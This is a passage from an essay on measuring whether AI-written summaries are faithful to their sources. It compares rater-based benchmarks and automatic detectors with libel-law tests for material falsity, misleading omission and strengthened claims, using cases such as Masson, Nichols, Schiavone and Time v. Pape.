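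- "Unwanted" meant a clear error that the passage contradicted, or that neither the passage nor general knowledge supported.
- "Benign" meant a clear addition that a reader would accept or welcome, because common sense, reasoning or general knowledge supported it.
- "Questionable" meant that the answer might depend on whom you asked.

Two or three people annotated each summary, and each annotator's worst label applied to the whole summary. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear labels, unwanted and consistent (no error). It fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases were also included as a separate category.

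Even these figures overstate how reliable a single rater is, because the annotators had discussed their disagreements first. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Background knowledge mattered too. In a pilot run, the annotators struggled with passages that relied on European sports terms, and the team removed those passages.

The choice of label affects which model looks best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models if only unwanted errors count, with errors in 49% of its summaries, but joint seventh if all three labels count, with errors in 84%.

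Whether an addition counts as "benign" depends mainly on whether it is true, so the label doesn't match the legal idea of an immaterial error, though it sounds similar. If a summary of Frederick Price's sermon added that he was rich, an annotator could call the addition benign, although it might mislead readers about what he had preached. If a summary gave the wrong day for the Harbour Grill's closure, the error would be "unwanted" even if it was harmless, because the story contradicts it.

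Bao and colleagues also tested twelve automatic detectors on the summaries. The detectors' balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%; guessing would give 50%. The team had picked these passages because popular detectors disagreed about the summaries, and when two detectors disagree, one must be wrong. The scores therefore reflect how 2024 detectors performed on unusually hard cases.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on the same material with a method called FaithJudge. Before judging a summary, a language model is given the annotators' labels for the other nine summaries of the same article. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84%, and having several models vote did not improve on that. Without the labelled examples, o3-mini reached at most 68.8%.

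That 84% covers only summaries labelled unwanted or consistent. Tamber and colleagues left out the grey cases, labelled benign or questionable, which made up 151 of the 750 summaries in their version of the dataset. When they ran the judge on those, it passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries and 29 of the 67 questionable ones, and rejected the rest. The examples helped the judge apply the annotators' standard where the annotators had one. They also make the method laborious to extend, since people must first annotate several summaries of each new article.

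Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, suggest that some disagreements between raters come from the summary rather than from careless rating. They call a summary ambiguous if it has more than one correct reading and the source supports one but not another. In their example, a summary says that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump had commented on both subjects, which the article does not support, or that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, which the article does support.

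Professional linguists checked 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts settled the final labels. They classed 131, or 17%, as ambiguous. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, so people can agree fairly well that a sentence has no single right label. When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, every automatic judge they tested agreed more closely with the human labels.

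Some of this ambiguity would matter less if raters had to decide whether an error was material. In another of the paper's examples, the source says a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they "jumped in". The source doesn't mention jumping, so a strict rater might object, but most readers would correctly understand who saved the boy. Asking about materiality wouldn't settle the Merkel sentence, because its two readings differ about what Trump had discussed.

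### Journalists who asked whether readers would be misled

Two studies of AI answers about the news came closer to the legal test. In the first, from February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists with expertise in the topics reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025), using seven criteria that included accuracy, attribution and impartiality (Digital Content Next, 2025). They found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in nine in ten (Tobitt, 2025).

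The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 of the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

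For accuracy, an answer had "significant issues" if its errors "could materially mislead the reader", and "some issues" if they would not. This test is close to the rule in *Masson*, but a journalist applying it doesn't have to consider anyone's reputation.

The journalists found at least one issue in 81% of the answers. They judged at least one issue significant in 45% of the answers and all issues minor in another 36%. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers, with accuracy in 20% and with context in 14%.

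The 45% doesn't measure how often an assistant changes what a source means. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no sources, and much of it comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, at 18% to 22%, but the accuracy question was mostly about whether the facts were right. For example, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. That answer may have been faithful to the article, but it was almost 20 years out of date.

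Some of the examples can be compared with the passages in *Masson*. A union leader had told the BBC that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity changed the quotation to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of that size. The EBU report lists this as an altered quotation, but readers would probably understand much the same complaint. In another answer, ChatGPT said Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man was exonerated. The BBC's story said the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist called the error "materially unfair" to the police, presumably because it made them look slow to act.

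The study has weaknesses as a test of raters. Its published method doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. Project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue, which would catch false alarms more reliably than missed errors. The journalists were also assessing how AI companies handled work by the journalists' own employers.

In the BBC's share of the new ratings, 37% of 237 answers had significant issues, down from 51% of 362 in the first round. This suggests some progress, especially since the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. The underlying models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so neither round tested the assistants of late 2026.

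The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared, and in July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 figures. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes other recent work in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement. Raters who checked only individual facts would miss such failures.

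### The all-sentences rule

Most benchmarks assume that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Under this all-sentences rule, a summary is only as good as its worst sentence. If *sᵢ* is 1 when sentence *i* is faithful and 0 when it isn't, the strict score for a summary of *N* sentences is the minimum:

*strict score = min(s₁, …, s_N)*

The alternative is to take the average:

*average score = (1/N) × Σᵢ sᵢ*

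Suppose a summary has three sentences and the last one is wrong. The sentence scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. The summary fails under the strict rule, which uses the minimum, but a rater who goes by overall impression may well accept it.

The August 2026 study *Averaging Bias* tested which score better matches the labels in four collections of summaries. Most of the original labels covered whole summaries, so the researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately. They combined the sentence scores both ways and calculated how strongly each result correlated with the overall label.

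If sentence scores were perfect, a strict rater's labels would have a correlation of 1 with the minimum score and a lower one, though often only slightly lower, with the average. For a three-sentence summary in which each sentence has an independent 90% chance of being faithful, the paper's formula gives a correlation of 0.95 with the average. An average that fits at least as well as the minimum is therefore a sign that raters are not applying the strict rule.

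The model judges' mistakes complicate this test because one false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the average only slightly. A poor judge can therefore make raters look as if they are averaging. For each collection, the researchers calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before the test became unreliable, and compared that limit with the judges' error rates on the sentences that one person had labelled.

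These are the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge:

| Collection | Minimum | Average | Judges for which the average fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The two collections with the clearest results are weak evidence about human raters. HaluEval treated 10,000 existing news summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write 10,000 false ones. Since no raters assigned these labels, they cannot show how people weigh errors.

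Many of the texts in AggreFact-Other are answers or claims that the software split into fragments, and the person checking them could not label 54% of the sentences. Going by the usable sentences, only about 4% of the summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences. In the rest, the minimum and the average are identical. For two of the five judges, the *maximum* matched the labels better than the average did. Taken at face value, this would mean that raters accept a summary if even one sentence is right, which is hard to believe.

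The other two collections also contain labels already derived from finer judgements. For about a third of AggreFact-CNN, raters had marked individual errors, and the benchmark then rejected any summary with a relevant error. Those raters had no chance to average, though they could have missed errors. This collection also leaves little margin for judge error. The paper reports that the judges' error rates and their confidence intervals were safely below the limit, but its detailed figures show the upper ends of all five intervals above that limit.

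However, a small gap between the two correlations does not show that raters are strict. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the correlation for the average was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels came from raters who accepted any summary that was at least half right.

A more informative test used labels that people had given to single sentences. The researchers split more than 10,000 of these sentences into about five claims each. In all ten comparisons, the average claim score matched the human labels better than the lowest claim score did. But the researchers did not measure the judges' error rates on individual claims. When they checked 20 sentences that people had passed but all five judges had faulted, they confirmed only 9 errors, so false alarms may explain part of the result.

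The most direct evidence comes from an audit of whole summaries that had a faithful label but contained a sentence all five judges rejected. Such summaries made up between 2% and 40% of the supposedly faithful ones, depending on the collection. A member of the team reread up to 25 from each:

| Collection | Rejected sentences that were really unfaithful |
|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 10 of 13 (77%) |
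| AggreFact-Other | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The samples are small, and the researchers chose them because the judges agreed. The samples still show that a summary labeled faithful can contain a false sentence, though not why the rater accepted it.

### "A drop of poison"

Libel law considers how damaging a statement is in its context, so it uses neither the minimum nor the average. In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that under California law, it did not matter that only part of Malcolm's work was allegedly false. It quoted an earlier California case, *Washburn v. Wright*, which held that the test of libel "is not quantitative" and that one sentence can be enough, even in a much longer text. *Washburn* added that a drop of poison can kill, but that "weaker poisons are sometimes diluted to the point of impotency".

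Accurate sentences reduce the harm of a false one only when they change how readers understand it, as the bullet points did in the Frankfurt case about surgery. A newspaper that falsely calls someone a murderer cannot defend itself by pointing to fifty accurate sentences in the same article. But if it calls someone rude in one sentence and describes many kindnesses in the rest, readers may think no worse of that person.

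Two versions of a summary of the Harbour Grill story show how this differs from averaging. Both begin, "An inspector visited the Harbour Grill. The restaurant closed on Wednesday."

| Third sentence | Minimum | Average | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The refurbishment had been planned since summer." | 0 | 0.67 | Gets the season wrong (it was spring) |
| "The inspector ordered the closure." | 0 | 0.67 | Thinks the restaurant failed an inspection |

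Both versions fail the strict rule, and both fall on the same side of any cut-off based on the average. But a court would probably excuse the first and might well find the second defamatory.

### Careless errors or a gist standard

*Averaging Bias* suggests that raters take shortcuts, forming a general impression of a long summary because checking every sentence is tiring. But a rater could also notice a small error and decide that it doesn't matter, as a court does when it applies the gist test. Both kinds of rater would give the same label to a summary with one trivial mistake.

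Some of the errors in the audits seem like ones a sensible reader would forgive. One AggreFact-CNN summary included a line of website text inviting readers to click for Manchester United news. A summary of a council meeting cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, which matters only to someone who wants to look it up. Other errors are harder to excuse, such as a sentence saying that sales-tax collection had increased by 40%, when the source said that it stood at 40%, up from 32% at the same point a year earlier. A rater concerned with the gist should have rejected that, so the rater more likely missed the error than forgave it.

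The other studies also give mixed evidence on whether people notice errors. The broadcasters' journalists recorded minor faults in more than a third of the answers, so people do notice errors that they consider unimportant. If their only choices had been "faithful" and "unfaithful", some would presumably have chosen "faithful" for these answers. The FaithBench annotators, however, sometimes agreed no better than chance until they talked to each other, and Bao and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that even experienced people miss.

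An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could make two altered copies of an accurate summary of a medical leaflet, one with the leaflet's date changed from 2012 to 2002 and the other with a dose changed from "every twelve hours" to "every two hours". Both errors involve a number and should be about equally hard to spot. Each rater would judge one copy as a whole. Researchers would then point out the error and ask whether the rater had noticed it and whether they wanted to change their verdict. Careless raters would pass both copies about equally often and change their minds when shown the wrong dose. Raters applying a gist standard would reject the wrong dose from the start and stand by their decision to pass the wrong date. *Averaging Bias* used existing labels, so it could not include these questions.

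How to repair the benchmarks depends on why raters overlook errors. If they are careless, they should have to label every sentence. If they are judging whether the summary gets the gist right, labeling every sentence would lose useful information, and it would be better to ask them separately whether an error exists and whether it matters. Until the benchmarks are repaired, developers who choose the metric that best matches the overall labels may be choosing one that overlooks the same errors as the raters.

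### The rater and the reasonable reader

A rater is an actual person, who may be tired or may not know the rules of the sport in the article, while the reasonable reader is a standard for how people should read. Even if nine out of ten raters miss a false sentence, a court could still hold that a reasonable reader would have taken it in. Judges also disagree about what a reasonable reader would understand, as the *Masson* passages showed, but they don't settle this by counting how many people skimmed the text.

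Like the "generic reader" in Si and colleagues' definition, a rater has the source to hand. A rater who passes a summary that is "mostly right" may have just read the true version and so never been at risk of believing the false one. Someone without the source will probably find it easier to believe the false claim that the inspector ordered the Harbour Grill's closure because the other two sentences are accurate.

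## When a summary misleads by leaving things out

Suppose a local paper prints this court report: "A school bursar stood trial this week after £40,000 went missing from the school's accounts. On Friday the jury convicted her of false accounting for backdating three invoices. It acquitted her of theft." A model summarises it as "A school bursar stood trial after £40,000 went missing from the school's accounts. The jury convicted her of false accounting." The report supports both sentences, but many people who read only the summary will think the bursar took the money.

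In cases like this, the source supports every sentence of the summary, but a reasonable reader comes away with a false belief that reading the source would have prevented. The Harbour Grill summary misled readers this way by dropping the sentence saying that the inspector found nothing wrong. The "wrong man" passage in *Masson* was misleading in the same way. Dropping a hedge such as "may" is a different fault because it changes the remaining claim, and an entailment check can catch that change.

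### Why checking sentences and counting omissions both fail

The acquittal isn't in the summary, so an entailment metric doesn't check it. Under the all-sentences rule, deleting a sentence from the summary can't lower the score. Training a model on this score alone wouldn't reward keeping the acquittal and would slightly favor dropping it, since the metric might wrongly mark any extra sentence as unsupported.

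If *F(T)* is the set of facts that a text *T* states, entailment requires only that *F(summary) ⊆ F(source)*, which allows omissions. Penalising every omission as well would require *F(summary) = F(source)*, which no real summary can meet.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, trained an embedding model on something close to the stricter rule. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are, and its similarity scores tend to depend more on wording than on facts. Adeola paired short passages with a longer rewrite that kept all the facts and a near-copy that changed one, such as "magnesium" to "beryllium". Before training, the model rated the accurate rewrite as closer to the original than the false near-copy in 0.42% of 8,327 test cases. After training, it did so in 29.37%.

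The model did worse on summaries after training. On SummEval, the correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of consistency fell from an already weak 0.206 to 0.020. Adeola attributes this to an omission penalty, since the model had learned to give lower scores when facts were missing, and summaries leave out most facts. The training data may have made this worse, because the instructions asked for rewrites 1.5 to 5 times as long as the original, so there were no examples of a faithful text that was shorter. Training also pushed the scores of many pairs of texts towards high similarity, which could have made them harder to rank.

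Counting missing facts is the wrong way to judge whether a summary misleads, even if the count is perfect. A summary of the court report that kept the missing money, the dates and the invoices but left out the acquittal would mislead readers by omitting one fact. A summary that read only "the jury convicted a school bursar of false accounting but acquitted her of theft" would be fair, even though it omits several.

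### A shooting in Memphis

In libel cases, courts have had to separate harmful omissions from harmless ones. In June 1971, the Memphis Press-Scimitar reported that a woman had shot Ruth Nichols in the arm. According to the article, the suspect arrived at the Nichols home, "found her husband there with Mrs. Nichols", and fired first at him and then at her. The article didn't mention that Mrs Nichols's own husband and two neighbours were also there. All five had been sitting in the living room, talking, according to the Tennessee Supreme Court's opinion in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978).

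Mrs Nichols sued because the article implied that she was having an affair with the suspect's husband. She testified that people had phoned her to say, "Oh, you finally got caught."

The newspaper argued in its brief that every material fact in the article was true, going through them one at a time, much as an entailment metric would. The court rejected this argument. It compared the article's effect on readers with the effect the truth would have had, as the U.S. Supreme Court later did in *Masson*. The court said readers who knew all the facts "could not conceivably" have concluded that there was an affair, so the article was false as a whole even if each statement in it was literally true. It sent Mrs Nichols's libel claim back for a new trial and dismissed her husband's.

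The article got one detail wrong. It said the shooting took place on "Thursday night", but the suspect had arrived at around three in the afternoon. The newspaper left the time out of its list of true facts, and the court didn't rely on the mistake. An entailment metric could have caught the error. Correcting it might have made the scene a little less suggestive, but readers would still have pictured Mrs Nichols alone with another woman's husband.

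The police arrest report placed only Mrs Nichols and the other couple at the scene, while the police offense report also mentioned Mr Nichols and the neighbours. The two sides disputed whether both reports were available when the reporter wrote his story. A model that had only the arrest report could give the same false impression without leaving out anyone its source mentioned. A checker should call this an omission only if the model also had the offense report.

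### An FBI memo without its last clause

*Schiavone Construction Co. v. Time, Inc.* (1988), a federal appeals decision from the Third Circuit, is closer to ordinary summarising because the magazine was condensing one short document. In 1982, Time was covering an investigation of Raymond Donovan, the US Secretary of Labor and a former part-owner of Schiavone Construction. FBI director William Webster had written in a confidential memo that the company appeared a number of times in reports on the disappearance of union leader Jimmy Hoffa, "but that none of these suggested any criminality or organized crime associations".

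Time reported that the name appeared in the Hoffa files and left out the rest of the sentence. It added that this "would surely have intrigued" the special prosecutor and the senators who had approved Donovan's nomination. Ronald Schiavone and his company sued.

The reporter, Sandy Smith, had taken down the memo word for word as an FBI source read it to him over the phone. He admitted leaving out the clause on purpose, partly because he knew other statements in the memo were wrong and so didn't believe it. The judges thought a jury could hold this against him, since he had doubted the memo but still trusted the part that damaged Schiavone. Smith could have reported the clause and explained why he doubted it. A model can do the same when part of its source seems unreliable.

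The judges held that Time's account was not a fair abridgement, because the missing clause "would have neutralized the last paragraph". They compared it with *Reilly v. Gillen*, a New Jersey case in which a political candidate publicised accusations against an opponent but left out that the accusers had dropped them all and that the opponent had been cleared. Leaving out the bursar's acquittal is very similar. The main difference is that the candidate stated the accusation, while the summary leaves readers to suspect theft themselves.

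The Schiavone judges left it to a jury to decide what readers would have taken from Time's paragraph, along with the questions of truth and malice. A jury might think the paragraph linked Schiavone to Hoffa's suspected murder, only to the Mafia, or to nothing disreputable. But the judges noted that the missing clause would have made the paragraph more benign on any of the damaging readings. This is useful for judging summaries because people often disagree about exactly what a text implies, as the judges in *Neely* did, but may still agree that a particular missing fact would have removed the harmful implications.

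The memo may have been wrong. FBI agents who later searched the Hoffa files said they found no mention of Schiavone, and the court sent that question back for more evidence. Either way, Time's account would be an unfair summary of the memo.

### The rule, and how much room it leaves editors

Under the Washington Supreme Court's general rule in *Mohr v. Grant* (2005), the plaintiff must show a false impression "that would be contradicted by the inclusion of the omitted facts", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. It isn't enough that the missing facts would have made the plaintiff look better.

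We can apply this rule by putting each missing fact back and asking whether readers would still hold the false belief. Adding "on Friday" to the bursar summary wouldn't stop them from believing she stole. Adding that she backdated three invoices explains the conviction, but readers could still think she did it to hide a theft. Adding that the jury acquitted her of theft corrects the belief, so the acquittal is the only omitted fact that is material under this rule.

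The summary only has to match the court report, which says the jury cleared her, even though an acquittal doesn't prove she never took the money.

*Mohr* concerned a Spokane television station, KXLY, which in 1998 covered the prosecution of Glen Burson, a man with Down's syndrome, for trespass and harassment at a kitchen showroom. The first broadcast included owner Eliot Mohr's account that Burson had refused to leave and made a threatening gesture across his throat. It left out that Mohr and his wife had twice before reported threats by Burson to the sheriff's department, which had already banned him from the property.

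One viewer was so angry that she drove to the showroom to confront the owner. She later swore that the omissions "created a false impression in my mind" (Washington Court of Appeals, 2003). That court thought the case should go to a jury, but the state's Supreme Court ruled six to three for the station (JURIST, *Washington court rejects defamation suit over TV news omissions*, 2005). Her testimony is evidence of what one person believed, but it didn't settle what a reasonable viewer would have believed.

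The justices also disagreed about the rule. Chambers, dissenting in *Mohr v. Grant*, broadly accepted the majority's view of the law but thought a jury should decide the case because reasonable people could differ about the gist of the story. Chief Justice Alexander (2005) voted for the station but wrote that "the absence of words, however, can never defame". Alexander still accepted that the remaining words can defame by implication. Since an omission misleads only through what those words suggest, the two views are closer than they look.

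A later Washington decision, *Yeakey v. Hearst Communications* (2010), makes the distinction harder to apply. The state's Court of Appeals accepted that missing facts can show that a statement leaves a false impression. But it also said that a plaintiff cannot sue over the negative implication of true statements, and the bursar's complaint would fit both descriptions.

Other courts give editors even more freedom. In 1983, Newsweek described a feud between William Janklow, the governor of South Dakota, and the American Indian activist Dennis Banks. It said that Banks had brought tribal charges against Janklow over an alleged rape, an allegation since acknowledged to be false, and that eight months later Janklow "was prosecuting Banks". But Janklow had started the prosecution before Banks revived the allegation. The article's order of events suggested revenge, much as the order of events at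 the Harbour Grill suggested a failed inspection.

In *Janklow v. Newsweek, Inc.* (1986), the Eighth Circuit conceded that the phrase "continued prosecuting" would have weakened the suggestion of revenge, and that a fuller chronology would have been fairer and more informative. Newsweek still won, over three dissents. The majority treated the suggestion as protected opinion and said that courts must almost always let writers and editors choose what to include, but it accepted that some omissions could be serious enough to change the result.

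In *Janklow v. Newsweek, Inc.* (1985), a panel of the same court had already rejected Janklow's complaint about other missing facts, including a lie-detector test he had passed and a medical examination that found no evidence of rape. The article had reported that federal officials found insufficient evidence to prosecute, and the judges did not think the omissions made the article untrue.

This latitude comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to decide what the press prints. A developer judging its own model's summaries has no such constraint, so it can insist on "continued prosecuting". It can also ignore the rules about intent, which protect writers from liability for readings they never meant but don't help a reader whom a model has misled. In New York, according to the law firm Abrams Fensterman, a plaintiff suing over true statements must make a "rigorous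 showing" that the text suggests its author intended or endorsed the damaging inference.

Summaries have to be short, so they should be allowed to omit some details. The New York Appellate Digest (2014) quotes a rule that leaving out "relatively minor details in an otherwise basically accurate account" is not grounds for a libel claim. But lack of space is a weak excuse for dropping the acquittal. If the acquittal doesn't fit, the model can leave out the missing £40,000 as well. "The jury convicted a school bursar of false accounting" is shorter than the misleading summary and gives readers much less reason to suspect theft.

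### Changing the source to see whether the summary depends on it

Two research projects from 2026 try to detect omissions automatically. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) starts with a fact that somebody has chosen to check. It replaces that fact in the source with a plausible alternative, leaves the rest unchanged, and uses a language model to calculate how probable the same summary is given each version of the source. The change should make the summary less probable if the summary states the fact, and should make little difference if the summary omits it.

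For a source *X*, an altered source *X′* and a summary *S* made of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), the calculation is:

*ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)*

*Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)*

To check the bursar summary, we could change "It acquitted her of theft" to "It convicted her of theft". These scores are invented:

| End of the summary | Original report | Altered report | Δ |
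|---|---|---|---|
| "… convicted her of false accounting but not theft." | −1.10 | −1.60 | 0.50 |
| "… convicted her of false accounting." | −1.20 | −1.25 | 0.05 |

The small Δ in the second row indicates that the summary omits the verdict on theft.

The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one left out the chosen fact. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With up to three alternatives for each fact, COVERAGE-TRACE scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the language model. The best of the other methods, an NLI model that checked whether the summary entailed the fact, scored 0.640. When the researchers used alterations meant for other examples, performance fell almost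 to chance, so the method responds to the chosen fact.

But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also changed the scores. Once Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, slightly below the NLI model's score, though the comparison isn't exact because four pairs had no usable rewording.

A bigger limitation for judging meaning is that somebody has to choose the fact first, which is outside the paper's scope. The method would give a low Δ for both "on Friday" and the acquittal, because the summary omits both. A low Δ can indicate that a fact is missing, but not whether the omission is misleading. Once somebody has identified the acquittal as important, it would be simpler to ask a strong LLM judge whether the summary mentions it. The study compared COVERAGE-TRACE only with small models and local versions of other methods, so it doesn't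 show that the likelihood calculation would do better than a strong judge.

### Comparing what two readers would understand

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the legal test. It studies news previews on social media, which consist of a headline and a picture. A language model first describes what someone would understand from the preview alone, then what they would understand from the full article. The model labels the preview misleading if the difference substantially changes the apparent nature or implications of the event. The missing fact emerges from this comparison, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

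For the bursar, the first description might be that a school employee took £40,000 and a jury convicted her. The second would be that she falsified paperwork but the jury cleared her of theft. The method should flag the summary and give the acquittal as the reason.

Keeping the two descriptions separate also prevents human raters' knowledge of the source from affecting how they read the summary. If they write down what the summary suggests before seeing the report, the acquittal can't influence their reading.

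The researchers built a set of 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, and kept back 1,000 for testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews, and the set includes only those on which they agreed. Three people then checked the test labels, and the paper reports over 94% accuracy. The researchers also trained a small model, OMGuard, to make the comparison. The table gives some of the test results:

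| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard (8B) | 88% | 16% |

OMGuard catches more of the misleading previews than any other model here, but its false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If only 50 of 1,000 previews were misleading, OMGuard would catch 44 of them but also flag 152 fair ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken. The much larger Qwen model would catch 38 and flag 38 fair ones.

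These results probably also make the task look easier than it is. Keeping only previews on which two models agreed removes many borderline cases, the kind that split judges in *Mohr*. The "readers" are also language models, although the human checkers found that the models' descriptions generally matched how people understood the previews. The models in the table are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

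Li and colleagues also had models correct misleading headlines by adding no more than three words. They found that most of the misleading previews lacked a specific piece of background rather than misrepresenting the whole story, so a small addition could often fix them. Rewriting the headline couldn't fix previews that misled mainly through the picture. In the bursar example, adding three words is enough: "The jury convicted her of false accounting but not theft."

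## When a summary makes a claim stronger or broader

A summary can also mislead by making a claim more certain or more general than it was in the source, often just by leaving out a word or phrase. For example, it might shorten "Police allege that she took the money" to "she took the money", or say that a drug works when the source said it helped people over 65 in one trial.

In 1961, Time magazine left out the word "alleged" when it quoted *Justice*, a new report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that dealt partly with police brutality. One paragraph of the report covered a lawsuit by James Monroe, a Black man from Chicago. According to the Commission, Monroe's complaint "alleged" that thirteen officers led by Deputy Chief of Detectives Pape broke into the family's apartment at 5:45 in the morning and made Monroe and his wife stand naked at gunpoint, and that Pape hit Monroe with a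 flashlight. Time quoted the paragraph at length but didn't indicate that these were Monroe's claims rather than the Commission's findings, and Pape sued for libel.

The article's writer and fact-checker admitted they knew the wording had changed, but said the meaning had not. In *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the magazine, with one justice dissenting.

The Court's first reason was that the source was ambiguous. The Commission had introduced the "alleged facts" of "11 typical cases of police brutality", and added that it had not determined conclusively who was right in any of them. But calling them typical cases of brutality implied that they had happened. The Commission also used these incidents as its only evidence that brutality was a serious and continuing problem, which implied that it believed them. Leaving out "alleged" was therefore one of several rational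 interpretations of the source. In *Masson*, the Court later refused to extend this defence to quotations.

The second reason was that Pape, as a public official, had to prove that Time knew its account was false or seriously doubted it. Neither was true of staff who sincerely thought the Commission believed Monroe's allegations. The Court warned that its decision did not make the word "alleged" unnecessary in reports that damage reputations.

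Neither reason makes Time's account a good summary. Its readers would have thought the Commission had established what happened in the Monroes' apartment, but the Commission had expressly left that to the courts. A jury in Monroe's lawsuit found Pape liable in 1963 and awarded $8,000, but that doesn't change what the Commission wrote two years earlier.

Time also broadened a claim when it told readers that the report's facts "were carefully investigated by field agents". The Commission had mentioned staff field investigations as only one of several kinds of support, which varied from case to case. The Court quotes both passages in its opinion but doesn't compare them.

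### The Chase levels

English courts rank accusations on a scale that comes from *Chase v News Group Newspapers*, a 2002 Court of Appeal decision. Words at Level 1 mean that a person is guilty of something, at Level 2 that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person, and at Level 3 that there are grounds to investigate.

Chamberlain (2026), in *Pearson v Chief Constable of Essex Police & another*, applied the scale to press statements about a complaint that a social media post had incited racial hatred. On 13 November 2024, Essex Police wrote that officers had visited an unnamed woman to arrange a voluntary interview, and that this was "an investigative stage review – nothing more". Allison Pearson, the journalist who sued over the statements, argued for Level 2. Chamberlain chose Level 3, grounds to investigate, because ordinary readers know that the police look into complaints before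 deciding whether to take them further. On 21 November the police added that there would be no charges or further action, which Chamberlain held was a "complete antidote" to the earlier Level 3 meaning.

A checker can measure a shift by assigning one level to the source and another to the summary. Here are three possible summaries of the first police statement, with levels that are illustrations rather than court rulings:

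| Summary | Level | Change from the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Police are looking into a complaint about a woman's post." | 3 | None |
| "Police have good reason to suspect a woman of inciting racial hatred." | 2 | One level stronger |
| "A woman incited racial hatred online." | 1 | Two levels stronger |

Courts already use the scale to distinguish texts about the same matter. Solicitors Journal's *Guerrilla Marketing Ltd v NGM Advertising* describes a series of business emails. The first, about a "Potential Issue", was at Level 3, while the second accused the company of "deceiving customers" and reached Level 2.

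The High Court (2022) described the levels as three points on a continuum, with shades of meaning between them, particularly between Levels 1 and 2. Because the levels are ranked but the distances between them aren't defined, a developer could count how many summaries moved up a level, but an average shift would mean little. The scale measures how strongly a text implies guilt, not how far a case has progressed, so it might not capture the change from an arrest warrant to "Netanyahu arrested".

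Counting cautious words won't give the right level either. The sender of a complaint to church bodies argued that her email was only at Level 3 because it ended with "Please investigate". But Solicitors Journal's *High Court settles meaning of church complaint email in Ameyaw v Anthony* reports that the judge read the email, which also compared the man she complained about to "a robber and a thief", as an allegation of guilt. Solicitors Journal's *Stephen Belafonte v News Group Newspapers* reports that a celebrity news article contained accusations at different levels, so a checker should grade each accusation in a text separately.

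The repetition rule causes a more serious problem. It can also put "A neighbour says that Smith stole the money" at Level 1, so a summary that drops "a neighbour says" would show no shift, even though it makes much the same change as Time did.

The Court of Appeal's *Hemming v Poulton* (2025) makes this less likely. The claimant argued that a video discussing another person's allegation against him had to carry the same meaning as the allegation. The judges upheld a Level 3 meaning without deciding whether the allegation was true. They called the repetition rule a tool for working out how an ordinary reader would respond to the whole publication. Anyone using the scale for summaries should take the same approach and also record who is making each claim.

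### Strengthening, weakening and entailment

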